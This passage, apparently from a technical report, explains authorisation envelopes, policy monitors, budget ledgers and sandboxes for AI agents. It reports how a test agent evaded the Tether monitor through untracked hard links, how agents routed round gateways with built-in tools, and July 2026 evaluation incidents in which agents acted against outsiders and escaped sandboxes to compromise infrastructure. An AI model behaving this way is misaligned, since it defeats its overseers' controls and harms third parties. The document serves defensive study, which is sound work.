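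Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for similar flaws, all fixed by the vendors, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten its contents. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval window didn't show. Checking for recent changes would not have caught those 12. The approval has to identify the exact action, and the service has to compare the requested action with the approved one. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is little help in judging how common the problem is elsewhere.

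A service can also go wrong by combining two approvals that are both invalid. Suppose a ticket is now at version 8, and the records show this:

| | Ticket version it was given for | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval 3 | 7 | In force |
| Approval 4 | 8 | Withdrawn |

A careless service asks whether any approval is in force, and approval 3 is. It then asks whether any approval matches the current version, and approval 4 does. It makes the change, although nobody's current approval covers version 8. In symbols, the service has checked the first of these conditions when it needed the second:

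(∃J: J is in force) ∧ (∃J: J matches version 8)

∃J: (J is in force ∧ J matches version 8)

Signatures alone don't prevent this, because both pieces of evidence are genuine. The mistake resembles pairing a child envelope with the wrong parent. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates it only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

The remedy is to label each signed piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to, and to have the service accept only a complete set for a single approval. The service then checks that set and writes the change in one database transaction, so nothing it has checked can change before the write.

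One transaction can't cover two organisations' databases. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it issues a reservation, which is a short-lived permission to make that exact change once. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

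Santos-Grueiro's software took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the initial check, depending on the setting, than a simpler program that received the same evidence and applied the same policy. These figures therefore don't include the full time spent checking. The whole sequence, with the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for a toner order.

Refusing valid work may be a bigger problem than the delay. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket at once, one succeeded. Its change moved the ticket to a new version, so the other 15 approvals no longer matched. Refusing those 15 changes is right if each approver needed to see the latest ticket, but a nuisance if the first change was to a field that didn't matter to the others.

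### What the proofs cover

Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and some designers now use mathematical proof for part of that analysis. Each proof applies to a model of the system, and its guarantees depend on conditions that the running software has to meet.

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of every message and tool result that may have influenced an action. Its policies are in Datalog, the rule language that Biscuit tokens also use. This one blocks an email to an outsider if the email may depend on both untrusted text and secret data:

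```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Other rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the graph, from a document to any message that may depend on it. For a finite set of facts, the evaluation always finishes and has exactly one result, so the verdict is deterministic. Palumbo and colleagues argue from the monitor's construction that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it receives describe events faithfully.

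The FORGE paper's own test shows why the first condition matters. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with hidden malicious instructions, one FORGE policy reduced attacks counted as successful from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent of runs. The lower figure includes attempts that FORGE blocked, and without them the rate was 0.2 per cent. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not intercept. The policy also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

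Tether, from Google DeepMind and university researchers, checks the commands that agents run on a computer. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so Tether first runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the effects it observes into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" or "upload", and makes them real only if the policy permits every action. If the agent copies a secret file into a harmless report, Tether marks the report as secret too, and then refuses an upload command that it would have allowed before the copy.

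Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. They proved four properties of the language:

- Adding a permissive rule never overrides a rule that denies an action.
- A policy can't permit anything that a policy it is required to follow forbids.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A refused action leaves Tether's record of labels and privileges unchanged.

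The third property means that an earlier rule can't stop a later one from taking effect, as it can in Kroehl's format. The researchers also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working context if none was there at the start. These results hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length, which testing could not establish.

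The proofs don't cover the translation from a real command to abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, the policy engine will apply its rules correctly but still approve an upload that it should have refused. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. At first the agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. One gap was that Tether did not track hard links, which give the same file a second name. After three rounds of repairs the agent no longer succeeded, but there were only ten tasks, and the result shows only that this agent found no further gaps.

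On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly stopped 4.7 per cent of harmless runs. These results are impressive but probably overstate Tether's performance, because the researchers excluded runs that used background processes or databases and refined the policy on recordings from the same benchmarks. They also found that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other required judgments about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a file the agent was allowed to edit contained malicious code.

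Santos-Grueiro also used Lean to prove that a service following the commit-time procedure never makes a change without a complete, current approval. The proof assumes that every change goes through the service, that the check and the write are indivisible, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. It does not show that the Python programs in the experiments match the Lean model.

The procurement envelope needs much less translation than Tether does. A call to `place_order` already names the supplier and the amount, so the enforcement point doesn't have to work out the effect from a program's behaviour. That advantage disappears if the company also lets the agent run arbitrary commands on a machine that can reach Alder's website.

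## Can an envelope cap spending and the acquisition of new resources?

The procurement envelope sets a 500-dollar spending limit, but another component has to track the remaining balance, and every enforcement point that accepts orders has to use that balance.

Delegation makes a spending cap harder to enforce. Suppose the procurement agent derives one envelope for a sub-agent that buys from Alder and another for a sub-agent that buys from Birch, and copies the 500-dollar total into both. Neither envelope grants more than its parent, so both pass the narrowing rules. Alder's and Birch's enforcement points each add up only the orders they receive and stop at 500 dollars. The company can then pay 1,000 dollars, even though every signature is valid and neither sub-agent has exceeded its limit.

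Prakash's identity tokens have a field called `budget_usd`, which no delegation can raise. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that this field sets a ceiling for each token but doesn't keep a running balance, so the software that runs the agents still has to add up the spending. If two agents hold copies of a permission to spend the last dollar, both may spend it. Copies of a permission to look up prices don't cause this problem, because one agent's use of the permission takes nothing from the other.

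The simplest remedy is to send all orders through one gateway that keeps one balance, and checks and deducts each order in a single step. The number of copies then doesn't matter. But every order depends on the gateway being up, and suppliers that run their own checks have to ask it for the balance. A company that wants its sub-agents to work independently has to divide the money among them first.

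### Dividing the budget

*Agent Contracts* gives the basic rule for dividing a budget B among n sub-agents, where bᵢ is the share of sub-agent i:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The rule applies to each resource separately, so the orchestrator must divide the 100 paid calls separately from the money. It might give 300 dollars to the Alder buyer and 150 to the Birch buyer, and hold back 50. *Agent Contracts* suggests a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent, and its scheme returns anything left unspent by a finished sub-agent to a shared pool.

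The framework's test of this rule used three agents in sequence, which researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. In 50 trials the orchestrator never allocated more than the total, as expected, because the code rejects any allocation that breaks the rule. A more informative result is that one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use.

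The overrun happened because the monitor checks between actions, and a model call's token use is known only after the call ends. For example, an agent that has used 39,000 tokens is still within its budget, so the monitor lets it make another call. If that call uses 17,000 tokens, the total reaches 56,000 before the monitor can block further calls. Any service that bills by use has the same problem. The toner order doesn't, because its price is in the tool call and the enforcement point can check it beforehand.

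Late checks still prevent the worst overruns. *Agent Contracts* describes two agents at one company that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. With a sensible budget, even a monitor that detected an overrun one call late would have ended that loop on the first day.

In another of its experiments, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With limits, they used 90 per cent fewer tokens on average and solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without limits. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents also had at most three rounds of revision with limits and six without, so the saving doesn't come from the token budget alone.

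### Reserving the money first

To stop a call before it breaks the limit, the software has to set aside the most that the call could cost. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that does this. Before building it, Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets. The reports date from 2023 to 2026 and come from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Because Khan looked for projects where such problems had come up, the reports show that overruns recur in independently written software but not how common they are.

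Khan's program estimates the highest possible cost of a model call and subtracts it from the budget, or refuses the call if the budget is too small. Once the provider reports the actual cost, the program refunds the difference. In 160 live sessions with varied model settings, no session exceeded its cap and the program never wrongly refused a call.

This safety leaves money idle because the default estimate is four to six times the actual cost. A call that will cost one dollar may need five dollars free. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls is typically about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input nearly removes the excess, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. None of the three estimates is reliable for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length may not cover.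 This is a serious limitation because such models are a natural choice for long tasks.

Khan also tackles the copying problem. In an ordinary program, a budget is a number, and any part of the program can copy a number. Khan instead makes it an object in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks who owns each value. The program can move the object but not copy it. In simplified form:

```
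let (alder, birch) = budget.split(300, 200);
budget.spend(180);    // compiler error: budget has already been moved
```

Splitting the budget uses up the original, so the programmer can't accidentally give the sub-agents their shares and then keep spending the whole. Code that does both doesn't compile.

To test this, Khan had several sub-agents read a shared balance at the same time, each find that its own purchase fitted, and all spend. An unprotected Python version exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three careful versions never did, including an ordinary Python counter with a lock that admits one sub-agent at a time. The Rust object therefore helps programmers who would have forgotten the lock, but it doesn't give a tighter limit than a well-written counter.

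The compiler's protection covers only one program on one machine. If the Birch buyer runs on another server, the share has to be sent as a message, which can get lost or arrive twice.

### One approval, two transfers

Lost messages can also cause an action to be repeated when its approval allows it only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed a single transfer of 500 dollars. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply never arrives. The agent sends a second request, which looks like a new one, as a retried toner order does when it carries a new proof. The service therefore issues another single-use token, and the bank transfers another 500 dollars.

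Agents often repeat actions in this way. Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation went missing and 46 per cent after a timeout.

Their remedy, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's confirmation and not to the token. A database allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a second request for the same transfer finds the existing record. The record passes through three states:

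- Issued: the user has approved the transfer and no process has begun it.
- Prepared: one process has claimed the approval and received a fixed reference number for the transfer.
- Committed: the bank has returned a receipt with the same reference number.

Only one process can move the record from issued to prepared, even if several try at once. If that process crashes, the next one continues with the same reference number, so the bank can recognise the repeat. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate transfers as long as the receiver recognised repeats. Duplicates reappeared when the receiver ignored the reference number.

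CapLease gives the agent's software an authenticated document that describes the approval. Xu and colleagues compared it with a version that kept the same records on a server and gave the software only a reference to them. Both versions prevented every duplicate. The stored records provided the protection, and the document added only a description that other components could inspect.

The database also has to detect when two requests mean the same thing. Tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent requests that passed as new actions from 13.9 per cent to 0.9 per cent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent changes its plan after a timeout. It may alter the arguments, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the new attempt then shares no reference number with the old one.

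In CapLease, a changed transfer needs a new confirmation, so the user may notice the duplicate. The office envelope doesn't require confirmation of individual orders. If the toner order to Alder times out and the agent buys toner from Birch instead, the company may receive two boxes, with both orders within the envelope's limits. The budget still caps the cost of such mistakes, provided it also counts orders whose outcome is unknown.

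### Two payments become three

Zhu and Wang show what happens when a budget doesn't count payments. In their example, a coordinator is allowed two payments and allots one each to workers A and B.

| Event | Payments made | Left to spend, according to the ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coordinator gives A and B one payment each | 0 | 2 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request and no reply arrives | 1 | 0 |
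| The controller assumes that A has died and refunds its payment | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refunded payment | 2 | 0 |
| A's original payment goes through after a delay | 3 | 0 |

The budget was divided correctly throughout, and each step looked reasonable given the information available to the component that took it. The mistake was the refund, because when the timeout expires, the controller cannot distinguish a request that never arrived from a reply that is merely late. Waiting longer makes a late payment less likely but never rules it out.

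Zhu and Wang therefore require two conditions at every moment, including in the middle of a crash. They call the first ledger conservation:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

Every dollar of the original grant is in exactly one of six categories. For the office budget, the ledger might look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
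| Available | An agent may spend it | 160 |
| In transit | On its way to another agent, and neither may spend it yet | 100 |
| Reserved | Set aside for an order that has not gone out | 0 |
| Quarantined | Set aside for an order that may have gone out, with an unknown result | 60 |
| Committed | Spent, with a receipt | 180 |
| Forfeited | Written off because nobody could establish what happened | 0 |
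| Issued | The manager's original grant | 500 |

A ledger can add up perfectly and still miss a payment. In the trace above, it recorded two payments from a grant of two, while three took place. The other condition, effect conservation, ties the ledger to events outside it:

∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃! o: Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Obs is the set of payments the gateway has observed. Exactly one recorded operation o must account for each payment ι in Obs, and no operation may account for two payments. Exposure is the actual cost of the settled payments plus the maximum possible cost of the uncertain ones, and it must never exceed the grant B. The refund broke this condition because it left no money to cover A's late payment.

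### Reserve, dispatch, settle

To maintain both conditions, an order goes through three stages:

1. Reserve. One database transaction moves the order's maximum price from available to reserved. It also records the supplier and a reference number that stays the same on every retry.
2. Dispatch. Another transaction moves the money to quarantined and stores a signed permit for the order. Only then does the order go to the gateway, which checks the permit before accepting it.
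3. Settle. If the gateway returns a signed receipt, the ledger commits the actual price and releases the rest. If it returns a signed certificate that it never accepted the order and has blocked it for good, the ledger releases everything. Without either, the money stays in quarantine until evidence arrives or an administrator writes it off.

With this protocol, A's payment in the example stays in quarantine after the timeout. The ledger rejects B's extra payment, and the total is two.

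A crash just after the dispatch transaction can lock up money for an order that was never sent. Zhu and Wang accept this because sending the order before moving the money could result in a purchase with nothing set aside to cover it.

The protocol has been proved to respect the budget in an abstract model. It has also been tested by searching small cases and by crashing a two-process prototype at chosen points. The proof assumes that every order passes through a gateway that recognises repeated reference numbers and enforces the maximum price. Many suppliers will not offer all of this. If a supplier issues receipts but doesn't recognise repeats, the budget may permanently lose the money for an order that may or may not have gone through. If the only evidence of spending is the agent's own report, the ledger may balance without matching what the agent spent.

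Other designers also don't treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened. *AID-Guard* (2026) stores each request before sending it, and after a crash it only looks up the outcome or repeats exactly the same request. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) separates permission to send a request from evidence of its effect. Its 336 scripted recoveries, half on LangGraph and half on Temporal (software for running long workflows), gave identical results in all 168 matched pairs, so switching from one to the other wouldn't solve the problem.

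### Both sides of a broken connection

The ledger may itself be spread over several machines, and the connection between them can fail. Suppose the company runs agents in two offices, one payment remains, and nobody has assigned it to either office. When the connection breaks, the company might want two things:

- Either office can approve a valid payment using only its own records.
- The two offices together make at most one payment.

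Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both. If only one office receives a request, it must approve it. If both receive requests during the break, each has the same information as if it were the only one with a request, so each approves and the company pays twice. Random choices don't help, because any coin tosses that lead the offices to approve in the separate cases could also occur together.

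The solution is to assign the payment to one office before the connection breaks. That office can make the payment while cut off, and the other has to refuse it. Zhu and Wang credit this idea to older work on databases. The escrow method lets several transactions change the same number at once by reserving for each the right to change it by a certain amount. Bounded counters give every copy of a database its own share of the permitted subtractions, so a disconnected copy can keep subtracting until its share runs out. Zhu and Wang add ways to pass shares between agents and to handle payments whose outcomes are unknown.

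Separate shares can leave one buyer with spare money while another runs short. Suppose the Alder buyer has 250 dollars and needs 50, while the Birch buyer has spent its 250 and needs 60 more. The Birch order has to wait for a transfer, even though the Alder buyer has 200 dollars more than it needs. A transfer requires both sides to communicate, and the sender gives up the money before the receiver can use it, which explains the "in transit" category.

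Merging shares also risks counting the same money twice. Two sub-agents may send their results to the same reviewer, each reporting that 100 dollars remain. If both reports refer to the same 100 dollars, a reviewer that adds them up will get 200 dollars when only 100 remain. The protocol therefore never adds reported balances. It merges two shares only after confirming that they have no money in common, and closes both originals in the same step.

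### When a purchase brings new authority

A perfect ledger can control the company's spending, but not what an agent acquires with the money. A server, an account, a password or another agent's services can give the agent new powers, while paper and toner do not. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples.

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated server that can only read data. It orders the right product at the right price, and the payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid. But the server comes with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks, so the agent can now do far more than its user intended, even though it stayed within every spending limit.

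In another case, the agent is allowed one active worker under it. It signs up for a service under four names and gets four workers. The service is free, so this uses none of the agent's budget.

In the last example, an agent buys a credential and returns it for a refund, but the provider never disables the credential. The agent then buys another one. The ledger shows one purchase, but the agent has two working credentials under a limit of one.

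Inspecting the payment more closely would not help, because two purchases can have identical records and deliver servers with different powers. A check based only on the records must either allow the dangerous server or refuse the harmless one. Cloud providers already recognise part of the problem. Amazon Web Services, for instance, requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a set of powers to it. Zhu and Wang want a rule that works across providers and also covers free sign-ups and new agents.

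### Quarantine before activation

Their procedure separates the purchase from the right to use what it delivers:

propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The first three steps cover the order and any money. When the server arrives, a trusted program between the agent and the provider, called the broker, puts the server's credentials in a vault that the agent can't open. The broker then queries the provider to find out what the server can actually do. If the response leaves out something important, the broker assumes the worst case or leaves the server in quarantine.

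The broker then makes a new decision, based on that answer, about whether to activate the resource. It considers the new resource together with everything the agent and its sub-agents already hold, so it can apply rules about combinations, such as the one that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish but not both. The broker also counts resources across all envelopes that the same issuer has given to the same controlling party under the current policy, so an agent can't get a second worker by asking for a second envelope.

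If the broker approves, the agent receives a reference to the server but never its credentials. Each protected use of the server goes back through the broker, which checks that the permission is still current and issues a permit for that one action. A refund changes the payment record, but the resource is still counted until the provider confirms that it has been destroyed. Under these rules, the 20-dollar server stays in the vault, the second free worker never becomes active, and the second credential has to wait until the first is gone.

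Some providers send credentials directly to whoever places the order, so the broker never holds them and can't quarantine them. Zhu and Wang exclude such services unless a gateway can block access until activation.

They tested the procedure in 18 staged cases, nine with software from OpenAI's Codex and nine with software from Google's Gemini command-line tool. The resources were Docker containers (isolated environments for running programs) on a local machine. Two cases were legitimate and ran to completion. The other 16 contained a fault, such as an unregistered tool, a missing permit, a container whose settings changed after approval, or an attempt to use a permit twice. None of the 16 led to an unauthorised request to start a container.

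That result shows the parts work together, but it is weak evidence about real purchases. Scripts made the calls in place of a model, no outside provider took part, and the designers chose faults that their own checks were meant to catch. The 18 cases don't include the administrator credentials, the free workers or the refund. A separate simulation with 60 cases covers those kinds of failure. In it, the software rejected all 40 unsafe acquisitions and accepted all 20 safe ones.

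Getting the necessary facts from providers may be harder than checking them. Zhu and Wang list 39 facts that a broker needs before activation, and looked for each in 32 public documents, mostly from agent and payment protocols such as MCP and AP2. The fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations of fact and document, and no document supplied all 39. A company that wanted this protection today would have to write its own inspection code for each kind of resource it lets agents buy.

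### Why there is no general solution

No general method can work out, before an envelope is signed, everything that the agent could eventually gain through it. This follows from a result that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976. They modelled a computer system as a table of who holds which rights over what, with commands that can add or remove rights and create new users and objects. They asked whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could give someone a right that they shouldn't have. No program can answer this correctly for every system, because such systems can imitate any computer program, and a correct answer for all of them would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

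The result depends on the commands being able to add users or objects. Otherwise there are only finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle check them all. An agent that acquires servers, accounts and other agents keeps adding rows to the table.

The theorem doesn't prevent a broker from checking an individual acquisition when it happens, and it doesn't apply to every restricted system. Zhu and Wang avoid it by accepting only registered kinds of acquisition, whose rules always finish evaluating. Anything else stays in quarantine, so an agent that finds a useful but unregistered service can't use it until someone writes its rules.

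For the office job, the manager can avoid most of this work by limiting what the agent may buy. The sample envelope names two suppliers but no products. If Alder began to sell cloud servers, the envelope would allow the agent to buy a 20-dollar server. A list of permitted products would block that purchase, and nobody would have to check each order for administrator credentials.

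## How does an envelope differ from a sandbox?

So far the procurement agent has only called named tools such as `place_order`, but many agents can also write and run programs. An agent that compares prices, for example, might write a script to process two suppliers' catalogues. Companies usually run such code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, memory, network connections and operating-system services a program can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives two reasons for sandboxing agents: to prevent unauthorised access to the system and to limit the damage from a faulty or malicious tool. This differs from the purpose of a trusted execution environment, which protects code from the operator of the machine it runs on.

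### Filters, second kernels and virtual machines

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which code receives that request.

The lightest mechanism is a filter. On Linux, a feature called seccomp lets a process install a small program that the kernel runs before each system call to decide whether to allow it. The filter receives the call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory. Programs pass file names and server addresses as pointers, so a filter can block all new connections but can't allow connections to Alder while blocking those to Corvid. The restriction is deliberate, because a program could change the data after the filter had read it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with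 filters)*, filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for building one.

Containers, a common way to package and run software, combine such filters with memory limits and a private view of files, processes and the network. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in a permitted system call can expose the whole machine. A stricter filter reduces that risk but breaks more software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needed 224 different system calls.

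gVisor, an open-source project, places a second kernel between the program and the machine. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space, and handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself. If the program asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the real kernel never receives the request. gVisor makes a limited set of calls to the real kernel, under a strict filter of its own. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. The cost is that sandboxed programs can't use any Linux feature that gVisor hasn't reimplemented.

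A virtual machine gives the program its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation. Virtual machines typically take seconds to start, which is slow for short jobs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues built Firecracker at Amazon Web Services to make them small and fast. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. In 2020 its virtual machines started in under 125 milliseconds and each added less than 5 megabytes of memory. Firecracker itself runs inside another sandbox that permits only a short list of system calls, in case a bug lets code in the virtual machine take control of Firecracker. Brooker later argued for putting agents in a box.

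### Connections and payments

Suppose a script sends the 180-dollar toner order to Alder. It calls the kernel to open a connection to Alder's address and send encrypted bytes. A sandbox can allow or refuse the connection, but it can't enforce a 200-dollar limit, because an order for 1,800 dollars would use the same connection and look much the same from outside. The company could add a proxy that decrypts the traffic and reads the amount, but the proxy would then effectively be an enforcement point and would need a list of limits to apply.

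An envelope's enforcement point receives the tool call, with the supplier and the amount, so it can apply the 200-dollar limit directly. But it has no information about what the tool's code does afterwards. In *AGENTCAP*, for example, a token names an agent, an action, a resource and a declared intent. It also sets an expiry time and a call budget, and can list steps that must come first and combinations of actions the agent may not perform. Those terms determine whether a call may start, so a tool that then opens an unrelated file or fills the machine's memory doesn't violate any of them.

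### Four cases

| Case | Sandbox | Envelope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A script reads a password file on the agent's machine | Stops it if the file is outside the sandbox | Doesn't stop it if the agent may run scripts |
| A permitted payment goes to the wrong account | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the envelope lists the right account |
| A call goes round the tool gateway | Stops it if the gateway is the only way out | Doesn't stop it unless the service also checks envelopes |
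| A program exhausts the machine's memory | Contains it if someone has set a memory limit | Doesn't stop it |

In the password case, the enforcement point receives a call like `run_script("compare_prices.py")`, which doesn't show what the script reads. Sistla and colleagues found that Claude Code's model-based reviewer missed attacks hidden inside scripts for the same reason. If the sandbox doesn't contain the password file, the script can't read it, however harmless the command looks.

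That protection ends when the job needs the sensitive file. Tether, which judges commands by their effects, can let an agent read a company's inventory for a local check and still block it from uploading the file. But Tether also stops some harmless runs, because a command that searches every file in a folder opens the secret ones too, and Tether treats them as read by the agent. Such unintended reads accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless runs it stopped.

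Suppose the agent pays Alder's invoices through the company's bank, and a forged invoice gives a fraudster's account number. The sandbox has to allow connections to the bank for genuine payments, and the fraudulent payment uses the same connection. An envelope that lists Alder's account number blocks the fraudulent payment, but one that limits only the amount and the supplier's name allows it.

Kodathala observed the gateway case in tests with two agent products. Both had an external gateway but kept their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The models used those built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala's remedies are to disable the overlapping tools, block other outgoing connections and keep passwords where the agent can't reach them. Blocking connections is the sandbox's job. Withholding passwords protects a supplier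 that requires a login, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a website that accepts requests from anyone.

A faulty script can exhaust a machine's memory within a single permitted call and without spending any money. Linux can put the script's processes in a control group with a hard memory limit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, if the group reaches its limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills processes in that group but none outside it. Someone has to set the limit, because there is none by default. A finance manager could write a memory limit into an envelope, but the kernel or a virtual machine would still have to enforce it.

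### Why each needs the other

If an agent can run code on a machine with open network access, it can contact Alder or any other shop directly. The envelope is still valid, but nothing checks it, so complete mediation has failed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a tool for running commands can bypass higher-level controls when combined with unrestricted network access. It also warns that an agent's "harness", roughly what this account calls the orchestrator, doesn't provide isolation by itself.

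Isolation also protects the check. If the agent's scripts ran on the gateway's machine with the gateway's permissions, they could change the recorded balance or copy the key that signs the agent's proofs of possession.

Sandboxing only some tools leaves gaps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes an agent product, IronClaw, that sandboxes a tool when it calls the tool directly, but not when it reaches the tool through an MCP server. Another product, NemoClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which closes most such gaps.

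Even a sandbox with no gaps lets the agent misuse any connection the operator allowed. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox keeps access to everything the sandbox is configured to reach. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an agent that may read an internal data service, summarise the data with a model and write a report. The agent could leak secrets through those three permitted steps. A simple envelope would also permit each step, unless it included a rule about combinations, as *AGENTCAP*'s tokens do.

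### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

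The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI had given them internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", because the agents could do more than anyone meant to authorise. An envelope could have allowed only downloads from named sites, but only if the network had forced all traffic through an enforcement point. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test. It will also require a justification for granting internet access.

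Bhushan contrasts this with a "containment failure", in which agents defeat the controls around them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one, also from July. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. An envelope checked at a gateway would have helped little once the agents had another way out. OpenAI has since built network controls designed so that compromising one component doesn't give access to the internet, and in August it was still introducing more isolated sandboxes.

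Both organisations were running difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. AISI says it can't yet estimate the frequency.

### OpenAI's advice on combining them

OpenAI published its enterprise guide in August, the same month as its account of the incident. On the relation between permissions and isolation, the guide is blunt: "Policy permission is not enough." Permission to analyse customer records, for instance, is incomplete unless the agent's environment also limits where the data can go. The guide doesn't ask for signed envelopes by name, but it recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and one service. It assigns work to five places, which would look like this for the procurement agent:

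| Place | Its job, according to OpenAI | In the office example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and orchestration | Guide planning and ask for help | The prompt tells the agent to restock the office |
| Between agent and tool | Compare the proposed action with the task | The gateway checks the envelope |
| At the resource or destination | Enforce limits close to the system affected | Alder refuses orders above 200 dollars |
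| Runtime and network | Limit what code can do and reach | A virtual machine can connect only to the gateway |
| Detection and response | Find unsafe activity and let people intervene | Staff review refused orders |

The sandbox belongs in the fourth row. The envelope belongs in the second, and also in the third if Alder checks it too. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and testing it against likely workarounds as well as in normal use.

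The two together can still permit the wrong action. The guide describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, and the agent needs the connection to the payment system for its ordinary work. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which was never part of its job. OpenAI would limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments. An envelope could do this by marking renewals for approval, provided the enforcement point can tell a renewal from an ordinary invoice.

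Stopping an agent also takes two separate actions: ending its task and revoking its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave valid tokens with other services, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Shutting down the procurement agent's virtual machine stops its scripts but leaves its envelope valid. Withdrawing the envelope can block further orders, but a script already deleting files will keep running.

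## How does an envelope differ from capability-based security?

Several designers call their envelopes capabilities. Niyikiza, for example, describes each token as a capability limited to particular tools and arguments. The term has an older and narrower meaning in computer security, and whether an envelope fits that meaning depends on how the orchestrator uses it.

### References and lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder authority to use it. The idea dates from 1966, when researchers at MIT designed a system in which every computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. A program used an entry by giving its position in the list, so it couldn't refer to anything that wasn't on it.

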